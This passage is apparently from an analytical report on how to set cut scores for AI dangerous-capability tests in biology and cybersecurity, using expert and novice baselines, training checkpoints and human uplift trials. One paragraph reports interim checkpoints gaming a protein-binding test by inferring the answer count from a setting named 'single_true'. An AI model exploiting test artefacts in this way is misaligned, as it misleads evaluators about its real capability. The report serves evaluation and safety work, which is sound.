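Here n is the number of related models in a group, and r is the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family. If r is 0, every model counts in full. If r is 0.8, eight models count as about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models from the family can't raise the total above 1.25. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but even at 0.5, eight models count as fewer than two. Bramley's simulated examinees from three schools had the same weakness in a milder form.

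Similarities among one company's models can also shift the cut score. Suppose that all of a company's models were trained on detailed accounts of old browser flaws, and that this adds 10 points to each of their ExploitBench scores. A cut score set from those models will be about 10 points too high for models that weren't trained on the accounts. An equally dangerous model from another company could then score below the cut and be judged harmless.

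Using models from several companies would reduce this problem if one panel classified all of them against one definition. Combining the companies' own designations would not be enough. For instance, OpenAI's Critical level for biology and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern novel threats, but a model could meet one definition and not the other.

### When the definition changes

A model's category can change when a developer redefines the threshold, even if the model and its score stay the same. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold from significantly helping moderately resourced teams to functionally substituting for world-leading specialists, which made it harder to reach.

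Mythos 5 might well have been above the CB-2 threshold under the old wording, but Anthropic judged it to be below the revised one. Anthropic wrote that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That doesn't establish that the model met the old threshold, because a well-resourced group may be able to use help that a moderately resourced one can't.

Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a biology test. Under the old definition, judges place the top two above the threshold, so the cut score is 75, midway between 70 and 80. Under the new definition, they place only the top model above it, and the cut score rises to 85. If they place none above it, the higher group is empty and the method gives no cut score. A reader who saw only the cut scores might think that the test had become easier or that the first judges had been careless.

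Small differences in wording also matter to judges. In its discussion of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". MCNAIR says the company assesses whether models can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. A model that doubles a virologist's speed would meet the second description but perhaps not the first.

Standard setters should record which version of the definition each judge used. When the definition changes, they need to reclassify the old models before using those models' scores. This is easier if they have kept the original evidence, such as transcripts of the models' work, because they can't tell from a verdict of "above" or "below" how a model would be classified under different wording.

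### Making examinees to order

Developers can also create examinees. The easiest to obtain are smaller models, such as GPT-6 Sol and Luna, that companies already make to sell alongside a frontier model. They are from the same generation as the frontier model and usually less capable, so they help fill the lower group. But they may leave the important part of the scale empty. On the newer version of ExploitBench, no scores fall between GPT-6 Sol's 5.5 per cent and Astra's 31.5 or 39 per cent.

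Companies also tend to classify sibling models by their scores. In biology, OpenAI did not test Luna for Critical capability because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it means Luna can't serve as independent evidence of where a cut score belongs.

A specialised model may not score higher than a related general model. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber for security work but found that the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns. The difference shrank when both had 600 turns, so the ranking of related models can depend on the test budget.

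Training checkpoints could fill the gap. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves partway through training, and a long training run can produce many. If a model goes from 80 to 100 per cent on ExploitBench during training, some of its checkpoints will probably score in between. Experts could have each checkpoint attack the same browser and operating system. If the checkpoint at 88 per cent failed and the one at 92 succeeded, the developer would have a much narrower range for the cut score.

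That range would apply only to one model's path through training. A new model might acquire the same abilities in a different order, for example by learning facts about software flaws long before it can work on an attack for 29 hours. A checkpoint and a finished model that both score 90 per cent could therefore differ in how dangerous they are. The checkpoints also all belong to one family, however many the developer saves.

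Checkpoints can also reach their scores in unexpected ways. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim checkpoints worked out that exactly one would, because the name of a setting on the test computer included "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts and has since retired the test. Anyone who uses checkpoints as examinees should also read their transcripts.

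A developer could also train a model without hazardous data, for example by removing texts on dangerous viruses. Comparing it with a model trained on the full data would resemble Berk's comparison of uninstructed and instructed students. The two models could be alike in general ability and differ mainly in their training data, which is an advantage over comparing a large model with a small one.

It also has the weakness that Shepard saw in Berk's approach, because somebody must still decide whether the "instruction" made a difference that matters. A capable filtered model might work out the missing knowledge, or look it up if it has web access, and the unfiltered model might not be dangerous. Filtering would be even harder in cybersecurity, because good programmers also need many of the skills used to attack software. Such a pair could show how much a test score depends on hazardous knowledge,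 but the next frontier model may have learnt more than either.

Developers train helpful-only versions of their models not to refuse dangerous requests. These versions may come closest to what an attacker would have after bypassing a model's safeguards, and they let evaluators measure ability without interference from refusals. But testing a helpful-only version of Astra only measures Astra a second time, so it doesn't add another examinee to the reference group.

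The two measurements can differ in either direction. On the test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the standard Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On the test of predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45. OpenAI compares the more worrying of the two scores with its indicative threshold, which is a sensible precaution. The differences roughly show how much a score can move when the underlying ability has hardly changed, so a cut score that classifies the two versions differently is too precise for the test.

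## Human experts and novices as substitute examinees

Human experts are far easier to find than dangerous AI models, and developers already use experts' scores to set thresholds in several ways. None of these is the contrasting-groups method, which also requires scores from people who lack the skill. One published study has given both groups the same tests.

### Thresholds from expert scores

OpenAI suspects that a beginner trying to make a biological weapon would struggle most with laboratory work, especially the tacit knowledge that scientists gain through practice and rarely write down. Its four tests for High capability in biology therefore concern practical laboratory problems.

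Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false one. ProtocolQA presents a published procedure containing an error, and the examinee must explain in writing how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench does the same with unpublished procedures that scientists have used themselves. The fourth test has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Thresholds and scores in the table are in per cent.

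| Test | Questions | Experts | Indicative threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 36 | 31 (80th percentile) | 55.8 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 19 | 54 (80th percentile) | 41.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36.4 (80th percentile) | 48.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Pooled answers | 80 (consensus) | 63.3 |

The 80th percentile is the score that 80 per cent of the experts fall below. The virology test's figure is approximate, because SecureBio reported a 78th percentile of 30.8 and OpenAI rounded that score up to 31.

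OpenAI calculated the "consensus" score of 80 per cent by taking the experts' most common answer to each question and marking those answers as if one examinee had given them. Pooling removes many individual mistakes. If three experts each miss a different question on a three-question test, they all score 67 per cent, but their most common answers score 100 per cent.

The difference can be large. A multiple-choice test in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) had the same consensus figure of 80 per cent, but OpenAI put the median individual expert at 57 per cent. If this was the same test, as the matching figure suggests, Astra's 63.3 per cent is above the median expert's score but well below the threshold. Astra passes the threshold only when its refusals count as correct answers, which raises its score to 90 per cent.

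OpenAI's descriptions of its baselines have also changed. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the 54 per cent on ProtocolQA the "consensus expert baseline", while the Astra card in September called it the 80th percentile. These are different quantities, and it would be a coincidence if both were 54. Similarly, the virology experts' 22.1 per cent is a median in the April card and a mean in the September one. Astra's result on each test is the same under either description, but someone setting a comparable threshold for a new test wouldn't know which calculation to use.

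Anthropic uses the same virology test but sets a lower mark. When it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations in April 2026, it treated any score at or above the experts' average of 22.1 per cent as notable. For a task on designing biological sequences, it compared the model with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. It set one mark at their 75th percentile and another at their highest score.

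A cut score based on the best person's score depends on how many people take the test. The top scorer of 12 randomly chosen people is on average at the 92nd percentile of the population they come from, and the top scorer of 57 is at the 98th. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, defines its expert baseline as the best human attempt at each task, with at least two specialists per task. If there are only two, the better one is on average at the 67th percentile of specialists. A claim that a model "exceeds the expert baseline" therefore means little unless the reader knows which statistic the developer used and how many experts there were.

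### Why a percentile of one group is a different kind of cut

A contrasting-groups cut score depends on the scores of people both with and without the skill. In the earlier invented example, incompetent examinees averaged 45 and competent ones 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and the cut score was 57.5. The competent group's 80th percentile would be about 78 whether the incompetent group averaged 20 or 65, although at 65 the test would hardly distinguish the groups.

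A cut score at the 80th percentile of the competent group puts four fifths of that group in the lower category. The contrasting-groups formula would give a cut of 78 only if a false alarm were considered more than 180 times as bad as a missed danger. OpenAI presumably doesn't believe this, and its thresholds are only evidence for a later judgement. But the number of missed dangers still matters, because a model that scores below all the thresholds may receive no further study.

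The percentile also depends on how much the experts differ. If two panels both average 22 per cent but have standard deviations of 5 and 15 points, their 80th percentiles are about 26 and 35 per cent. The second panel's scores might vary more because its members come from more specialities. Recruiting a more mixed panel could therefore raise the threshold without any change in the danger.

Anthropic's use of the average is closer to the borderline-group method. It would be a reasonable version of that method if the typical virologist were only just skilled enough to give a beginner dangerous help. The typical virologist is probably more skilled than that, so the borderline score is probably below 22.1 per cent.

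A model may answer questions better than it can help somebody in a laboratory, so a developer might want it to beat most experts before treating its score as a warning. That is a reason to add a margin to the cut score, but the developer would need to justify the margin's size, and the experts' 80th percentile does not show how far test scores exaggerate a model's usefulness.

### How much a small panel can miss

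A developer who wants to set the cut score at the experts' 80th percentile needs to test enough experts to estimate it. The true 80th percentile is the score that 80 per cent of all suitable experts would fall below, including those who never took the test. Each randomly chosen expert has a 0.8 chance of scoring below it, so the chance that all 12 members of a panel do is 0.8 to the 12th power, or about 7 per cent. When that happens, even the panel's highest score would set the cut too low.

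The 12 scores on TroubleshootingBench therefore can't be used to set a 95 per cent upper limit for the true value. The highest possible limit is the top score, and the true value exceeds the top score of a 12-expert panel 7 per cent of the time. A panel needs at least 14 experts for its top score to serve as the limit. An analyst could calculate a limit from fewer by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, but 12 scores are too few to check that assumption.

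The table compares the three panels. Its last column assumes a standard deviation of 11.3 points, a rough estimate from the virology experts' scores. If those scores were normally distributed with a mean of 22.1, this standard deviation would put the 78th percentile at 30.8.

| Experts | Chance that all score below the true 80th percentile | Where the true value lies, with 95% confidence | Standard error, in points |
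|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7% | Above the sixth-highest score, with no upper limit | 4.6 |
| 19 | 1.4% | Between the eighth-highest score and the highest | 3.7 |
| 36 | 0.03% | Between the 13th-highest score and the third-highest | 2.7 |

Nineteen experts are enough to set an upper limit, but the range still covers nearly half the panel. With 36 experts the range is narrower, though the virology threshold could easily be five points too high or too low. These figures assume random selection, so they understate the uncertainty when the experts come from one laboratory or professional network.

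Astra's virology score is about 25 points above the threshold, so an error of five points would not change the result. The ProtocolQA result is less clear. It was the only one of the four tests on which Astra stayed below the threshold even with its refusals counted as correct, which gave it a score of 45.4 per cent. If the 19 scientists' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the true 80th percentile could plausibly be as low as 44, and Astra would already have passed it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the 19 scores without identifying anyone.

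### A cut score from novices and experts

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, provide the missing group. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some could use the internet but no AI, not even Google's AI summaries. Others could also use several AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

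Ten of the novices had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film or psychology. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it, so that each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. The other 47 had backgrounds in science, engineering or mathematics and could program. They did the longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

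Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, which raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. The largest difference was on a coding task about DNA fragments, where novices with AI averaged 77.8 per cent and those without it averaged 16.7. On a long virology design task, the novices without AI did slightly better, averaging 58.2 per cent against 53.4. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to find.

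Four of the sets had baselines from experts who could use the internet but not AI. Two of these sets, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (which asks about practical work with organisms that cause disease), give enough information for a contrasting-groups cut. If we weight the groups equally and assume their scores are equally spread, the cut score is midway between the average scores of the unaided novices and the experts.

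| | Virology test, per cent | Pathogen test, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Experts without AI | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| **Cut score (midpoint)** | **13.7** | **20.7** |
| Novices with AI | 27.7 | 41.3 |

The novices with AI scored above the cut on both tests, and above the average expert. On the virology test, however, their score of 27.7 per cent is below OpenAI's threshold of 31 per cent. The novices used several models, so their score doesn't classify any one model. But a model with the same score would be in the higher category under the midpoint rule or Anthropic's rule, and in the lower one under OpenAI's.

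The next table compares the three rules. The share of experts below each mark is again calculated by assuming a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 11.3 points.

| Rule for the virology test | Mark, per cent | Experts who would fall below it |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between novices and experts | 13.7 | About 22% |
| Experts' average (Anthropic) | 22.1 | About 50% |
| Experts' 80th percentile (OpenAI) | 31 | Nearly 80% |

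The disagreement no longer matters for the best models, because Astra scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos Preview 57.4, far above every mark. It could matter for small or specialised models, including those that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. It would also matter on a new, harder test if developers set its threshold in the same way.

Sampling error alone could reverse the result under OpenAI's rule. Lowering OpenAI's mark by two standard errors as a safety margin would take it from 31 to about 26, which would put the novices with AI above it.

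### How far to trust the midpoint

The midpoint of 13.7 is a rough estimate, partly because Zhang and colleagues report group averages but not how much novices' scores varied. Unaided novices' scores probably vary less than experts' scores, since most of the novices must score close to zero. When one group's scores vary less, the two distributions cross nearer to that group's mean. If the novices' standard deviation were 5 points, the cut score would be about 13, and if it were 3 points, about 11.

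The novice average comes from few answers. Zhang and colleagues used 60 virology questions and list two participants for each, which implies about 120 answers. If half came from people without AI, their 5.1 per cent average amounts to about three correct answers out of 60. Even if every answer were independent, that average would have a standard error of nearly 3 points. The midpoint's standard error would be about 1.7 points, smaller than the 2.7 for the experts' 80th percentile.

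A low novice score also has limited influence on the cut score, because nobody can score below zero. If the novices had answered nothing correctly, the midpoint would have been 11.1 instead of 13.7. A more capable lower group could move it further. For instance, biology students who averaged 15 per cent would put the cut score at nearly 19.

The groups also took the tests under different conditions. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and novices had up to an hour and a half. If the experts had been given as much time as the novices, they might have scored higher, which would raise the cut score. The novices answered only 60 of the test's more than 300 questions, and these may have been easier or harder than the questions used for the expert average. Neither problem is unusual, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities,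 asks developers to disclose such differences between human and AI testing, as well as time limits, resources and payment.

Motivation can also affect human scores. Zhang and colleagues paid the novices who answered the written questions $28 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The novices therefore had little reason to cheat by using AI, but also little reason to persist with a question that seemed hopeless. *STREAM* notes that if people weren't trying, or lacked time or tools, the human baseline will be too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is.

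A purpose-built study could remove most of these problems by giving 30 novices and 30 experts the same questions, time limits and incentives, and publishing anonymized individual scores. If both groups had a standard deviation of 11.3 points, the cut score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. At the rate Zhang and colleagues paid, 30 novices who each spent an hour and a half on 20 questions would cost about $25,000. Experts would cost more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

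### Choosing the people

The word "expert" covers people with very different skills, so *STREAM* recommends that developers state the experts' field, their education or experience, and how the developers recruited them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with *STREAM* and found that they gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and left out a few.

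The choice of experts depends on the capability threshold. OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 both cover help given to people with a basic technical background, so the higher group should consist of people who could guide such a person through the work. A scientist who trains new laboratory members may be a better choice than a famous virologist who hasn't done an experiment for twenty years. CB-2 covers replacing world-leading specialists, so an ordinary scientist with a PhD belongs in the lower group. A model that only matches this scientist's score can therefore provide evidence of safety under CB-2, even if the same score would be evidence of danger under CB-1.

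The lower group should be people whose advice would not be enough. For CB-1, that plausibly includes the science graduates the definition describes, since they are supposed to need help themselves. Most of the ten novices who took the virology test knew less than such graduates, so a group of graduates would probably score higher and raise the cut. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds would have been a closer match, but they did other tasks.

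Other studies choose comparison groups for other purposes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This makes sense for judging whether a system matches people in general, but most such adults would score near zero on a virology test. Using them as the lower group would produce a low cut score and therefore more false alarms.

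People who count as novices in the same study can differ in experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, scored participants' earlier laboratory experience from 0 to 30. The two groups averaged 4.3 and 4.6, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 4.2, so some participants had considerably more experience than others. A standard setter who recorded experience this way could check whether the more experienced novices also scored higher on the test, and leave out anyone who didn't belong in the lower group.

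Borderline people, whose advice would be only just good enough to get a beginner through the work, are harder to define. A scale that Anthropic's outside experts use to rate a model's help may help. It runs from 0 to 4, where 1 is comparable to a junior specialist with one or two years' experience, 3 to a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to a world-leading expert. A rating of 2 means specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time, and Anthropic treats a median rating of 2 or more as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability.

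If the line belongs there, the borderline group for CB-1 would be people somewhat more experienced than junior specialists but not yet full specialists. A developer could recruit 40 of them and use their median test score as the cut. The judges would still have to agree on who qualified, and years of experience are a poor substitute for having seen someone work.

A novice group can also be useful without experts. In an invented example, *STREAM* describes a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. Evaluators would reason that the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60 per cent lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score would only call for further testing. This is a sensible way to rule out weak models with little effort, but it can't determine the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

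### Whether an expert's score means useful help

Using human groups in this way assumes that a model with an expert's score could help a novice as an expert could. This is plausible. If beginners fail mainly because they have nobody to ask when an experiment goes wrong, a model that answers troubleshooting questions as well as a virologist gives them much of the help they lack. They can also use it at any hour without raising suspicion, unless its safeguards intervene.

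Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that this knowledge does reach the user. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests with expert baselines, despite having little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Safeguards did not appear to be much of an obstacle, since about 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

But the fourth test is a counterexample. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers basic laboratory techniques, the best model working alone scored 49.2 per cent, the experts averaged 32.5, and novices with access to AI averaged only 25.3. A threshold based on expert scores would have flagged that model, even though novices using such models still scored below the experts. On most of the tests, models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Some of the novices may have trusted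 the models too little, or been unable to tell good advice from bad when two models gave different answers.

All of these tests also end with an answer on a screen. A beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask, and may describe the problem without mentioning the mistake that matters. A human expert would often notice the omission and ask about it. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic complained that the model tended to elaborate on flawed plans instead of challenging them. A multiple-choice test that describes the problem accurately can't reveal this weakness.

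Anthropic's results for the same model show how wide the gap can be. Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times the experts' average on the virology test. Anthropic also asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Those who used the model did significantly better than those with the internet alone, but their procedures still contained an average of 4.3 out of 18 possible errors serious enough to guarantee failure. Anthropic had set the threshold for notable help at fewer than 1.8 such errors. The task is difficult even for experts, so the result doesn't rule out that the model could help a beginner with an easier one.

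The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because a model may be dangerous without matching an expert's score. A doctoral student who would score well below the average virologist can still teach a newcomer how to keep cells alive, and a model with the same knowledge might get someone past the step where they would have given up. A threshold at the experts' average or their 80th percentile would miss that model. A cut score between those of novices and experts therefore seems more cautious than one at the top of the expert range, though it will produce more false alarms.

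A developer could test the assumption on people before applying it to models. Forty scientists, from students to senior specialists, would each advise several beginners on a harmless laboratory task by text message alone, as a model would. Judges who hadn't seen the scientists' test scores would then sort the scientists by whether their beginners succeeded. Comparing the test scores of the successful and unsuccessful advisers would give a contrasting-groups cut score for the ability that matters, which is helping beginners succeed. Advisers whose beginners barely succeeded would form a borderline group. If the successful advisers scored no better than the others, the developer would learn that the test can't measure this ability in people and would have little reason to trust it for models.

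## Using uplift trials to classify models

Human studies can also classify the models themselves. An uplift trial places a model above or below the capability threshold according to how much it improves participants' performance. The classified models then become the reference groups, and their scores on a cheap automated test determine the cut score for later models. The participants are not examinees, so they don't need to take the automated test.

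### From a trial to a cut score

The procedure has five steps:

1. The organisers choose an outcome that reflects the capability threshold, such as completing a series of laboratory tasks.
2. Before the trial starts, they decide how much uplift counts as reaching the threshold.
3. They randomly assign participants to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Assessors judge the results without knowing who had the model.
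4. They work out the range of uplift that is consistent with the results. If the whole range is over the bar, the model is above the threshold. If the whole range is under the bar, the model is below the threshold. If the range includes the bar, the model gets no label.
5. They repeat this for other models and compute a cut score from the labelled models' test scores, for example with the contrasting-groups method.

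Suppose the threshold is a rise of 15 percentage points in the success rate. One model raises the rate by between 20 and 40 points, so it is above the threshold. Another changes it by between −5 and 10 points, so it is below. A third raises it by between 5 and 25 points, so it stays unlabelled until somebody runs a larger trial. If the two labelled models scored 70 and 50 on the automated test, the cut score would be about 60, but this would be uncertain because each group contains only one model.

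The bar expresses a word like "meaningful" as a number and, like an indicative threshold, must be set before anyone sees the result. The organisers must also choose between a ratio and a difference in points, because the two can give different results. A model that raises success from 1 to 3 per cent triples it but adds only 2 points, while one that raises it from 40 to 60 per cent adds 20 points without doubling it.

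### The largest laboratory trial

The largest published trial in a laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Active Site, describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

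Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Staff told them the goal of each task but not the method, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Three core tasks formed a series that imitates making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three.

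| Task | Success with AI, per cent | Success with internet only, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes with a pipette | 82 | 78 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 10 | 7 |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2** | **6.6** |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63 per cent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of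 them.

The models were less useful for assembling DNA because they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. That makes sense for skills such as keeping cells free of contamination, which are easier to copy from a video than from text.

Assessors received the samples mixed together and did not know which group had produced them, so their opinions of AI could not influence the results. After the trial, but before anyone compared the groups, Hong and colleagues lowered the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little material to reach it. A trial's outcome also depends on a pass mark, and this one needed more piloting.

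### "No significant difference" is not "no uplift"

Hong and colleagues had assumed completion rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without it. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted lower rates, of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it, but even these were far too high. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants can substantially change the result when only about 6 per cent succeed.

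The trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, at the success rate the internet group actually achieved. If a developer calls a model "below" whenever the difference is not significant, a trial like this one has nearly a two-in-three chance of clearing a model that doubles the odds. A smaller trial would be even more likely to clear it, so the rule gives developers an incentive to run underpowered trials.

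The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting completions by about three quarters to multiplying them by more than two and a half.

To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) They estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

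The label for the mid-2025 models depends on the threshold, and the table applies four possible thresholds. The range in percentage points comes from a standard calculation on the nine completions.

| Uplift that counts as reaching the threshold | Range consistent with the data | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 15 more points of core-sequence completion | 10 points fewer to 7 points more | Below |
| 5 more points of core-sequence completion | 10 points fewer to 7 points more | None |
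| Three times the success on a typical task | 0.74 to 2.62 times | Below |
| Twice the success on a typical task | 0.74 to 2.62 times | None |

So the trial shows that these models fell well short of the 21.6-point improvement its organisers had planned for, but it can't rule out that they gave dangerous help. A developer who wants a label anyway can weigh the harm of missing a danger against the harm of a false alarm. If the pooled estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the true ratio is above 2. Someone who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should call a model "above" whenever that chance is over 10 per cent, and would do so here.

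Participants could switch between models, so any label would apply to the models as a set. If the set is below the bar, each model in it probably is too, but had the set been above the bar, nobody could have said which model was responsible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Opus 4.1 for the last five days, so the result is weak evidence about those two.

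A "below" label would also conflict with a cut score set from experts' scores. In an account of the trial published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of its researchers reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A cut score at the experts' 80th percentile would therefore have flagged o3. If the trial's label is right, the cut score should be above o3's score.

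But the trial may have underestimated the models. Its results depended on the participants' skill in using the models as well as on the models' ability, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The group had received only four hours of training in using AI. On the other hand, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

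### Trials with a handful of people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

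On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who had no AI. The paper gives totals of four and three after a second attempt, but it describes only one further success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large favouring AI would appear about one time in four. With one success in the internet group, all five AI users would have had to succeed for the gap to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not measure what either group could do without that help.

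Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power, because people differ too much and success is hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where and how a model helps. This approach is good for deciding which kinds of help a developer should block, but it doesn't work for classification, where the standard setter needs a yes or no and some idea of how often that answer will be wrong.

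Their advice on choosing a task is more useful here. They recommend one that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because a trial can't detect uplift on a task that everyone can already do. Anthropic had this problem in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift, but also that everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Classifying the model as "below" on that evidence would have been a mistake, since a much better model might have got the same result.

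Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their task was so hard that almost everyone failed. Ideally, people with only the internet would nearly always fail the task, and a dangerous model would make it fairly easy. But the organisers can't be sure a task meets both conditions until they have tried it with a dangerous model.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the task into parts that participants can attempt even if they failed the part before. In the larger trial, participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the trial couldn't measure how those who failed early would have done later. Separate parts give more data from each participant, but a standard setter must then decide how many parts amount to dangerous help.

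### Anthropic's planning and protocol trials

Writing a plan takes days instead of weeks, and Anthropic has run several trials in which participants only write plans. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had 8 to 10 members, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed scoring guide. Anthropic reports that participants with Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. It calls such trials imperfect proxies, because a written plan does not test practical skill, access to materials or persistence.

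In the virus-recovery trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had set the threshold for notable help at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. Any one critical failure would ruin the procedure. Each participant had 16 hours to work, and none had a background in weapons or defence. The table includes results for two earlier models.

| Who wrote the procedures | Number | Average critical failures |
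|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |
| **Bar for notable help** | | **under 1.8** |

By this criterion, all three models are below the bar. Even the best procedure written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. The bar applies to the quality of the finished procedure, not how much the model improved it, so the small size of the internet-only groups (11 people in the Opus 4.5 trial and 6 in the later one) does not affect this result. If the biologists had averaged 1.5 failures without AI, a useless model could have passed. A standard setter who wants a label for uplift should also require a minimum difference from the internet-only group.

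It is also unclear why the bar is 1.8. If each of the 18 mistakes occurred independently in a tenth of procedures, giving 1.8 mistakes per procedure, about 15 per cent of procedures would contain none. At the average of 4.3, fewer than 1 per cent would. Mistakes probably cluster in the weaker procedures, which would raise both figures. Still, a bar stated as the share of procedures that would work would be easier to relate to a capability threshold.

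The model working alone did slightly better than the average biologist who used it. Even so, replacing the people with cheaper automated runs would defeat the purpose of the trial, which was to base the label on evidence from outside automated tests.

In a second exercise, Anthropic gave ten biologists Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Even one plan would have counted as notable if graders judged it credibly executable and substantially improved by the model, and if it was better than earlier models allowed. No plan met this standard. However, if one in ten such biologists could produce a notable plan, a group of ten would still include none of them about 35 per cent of the time. The exercise also had no group working without AI, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed.

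Anthropic took another approach in September 2026 with Mythos 5.1. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed defences against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and that the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

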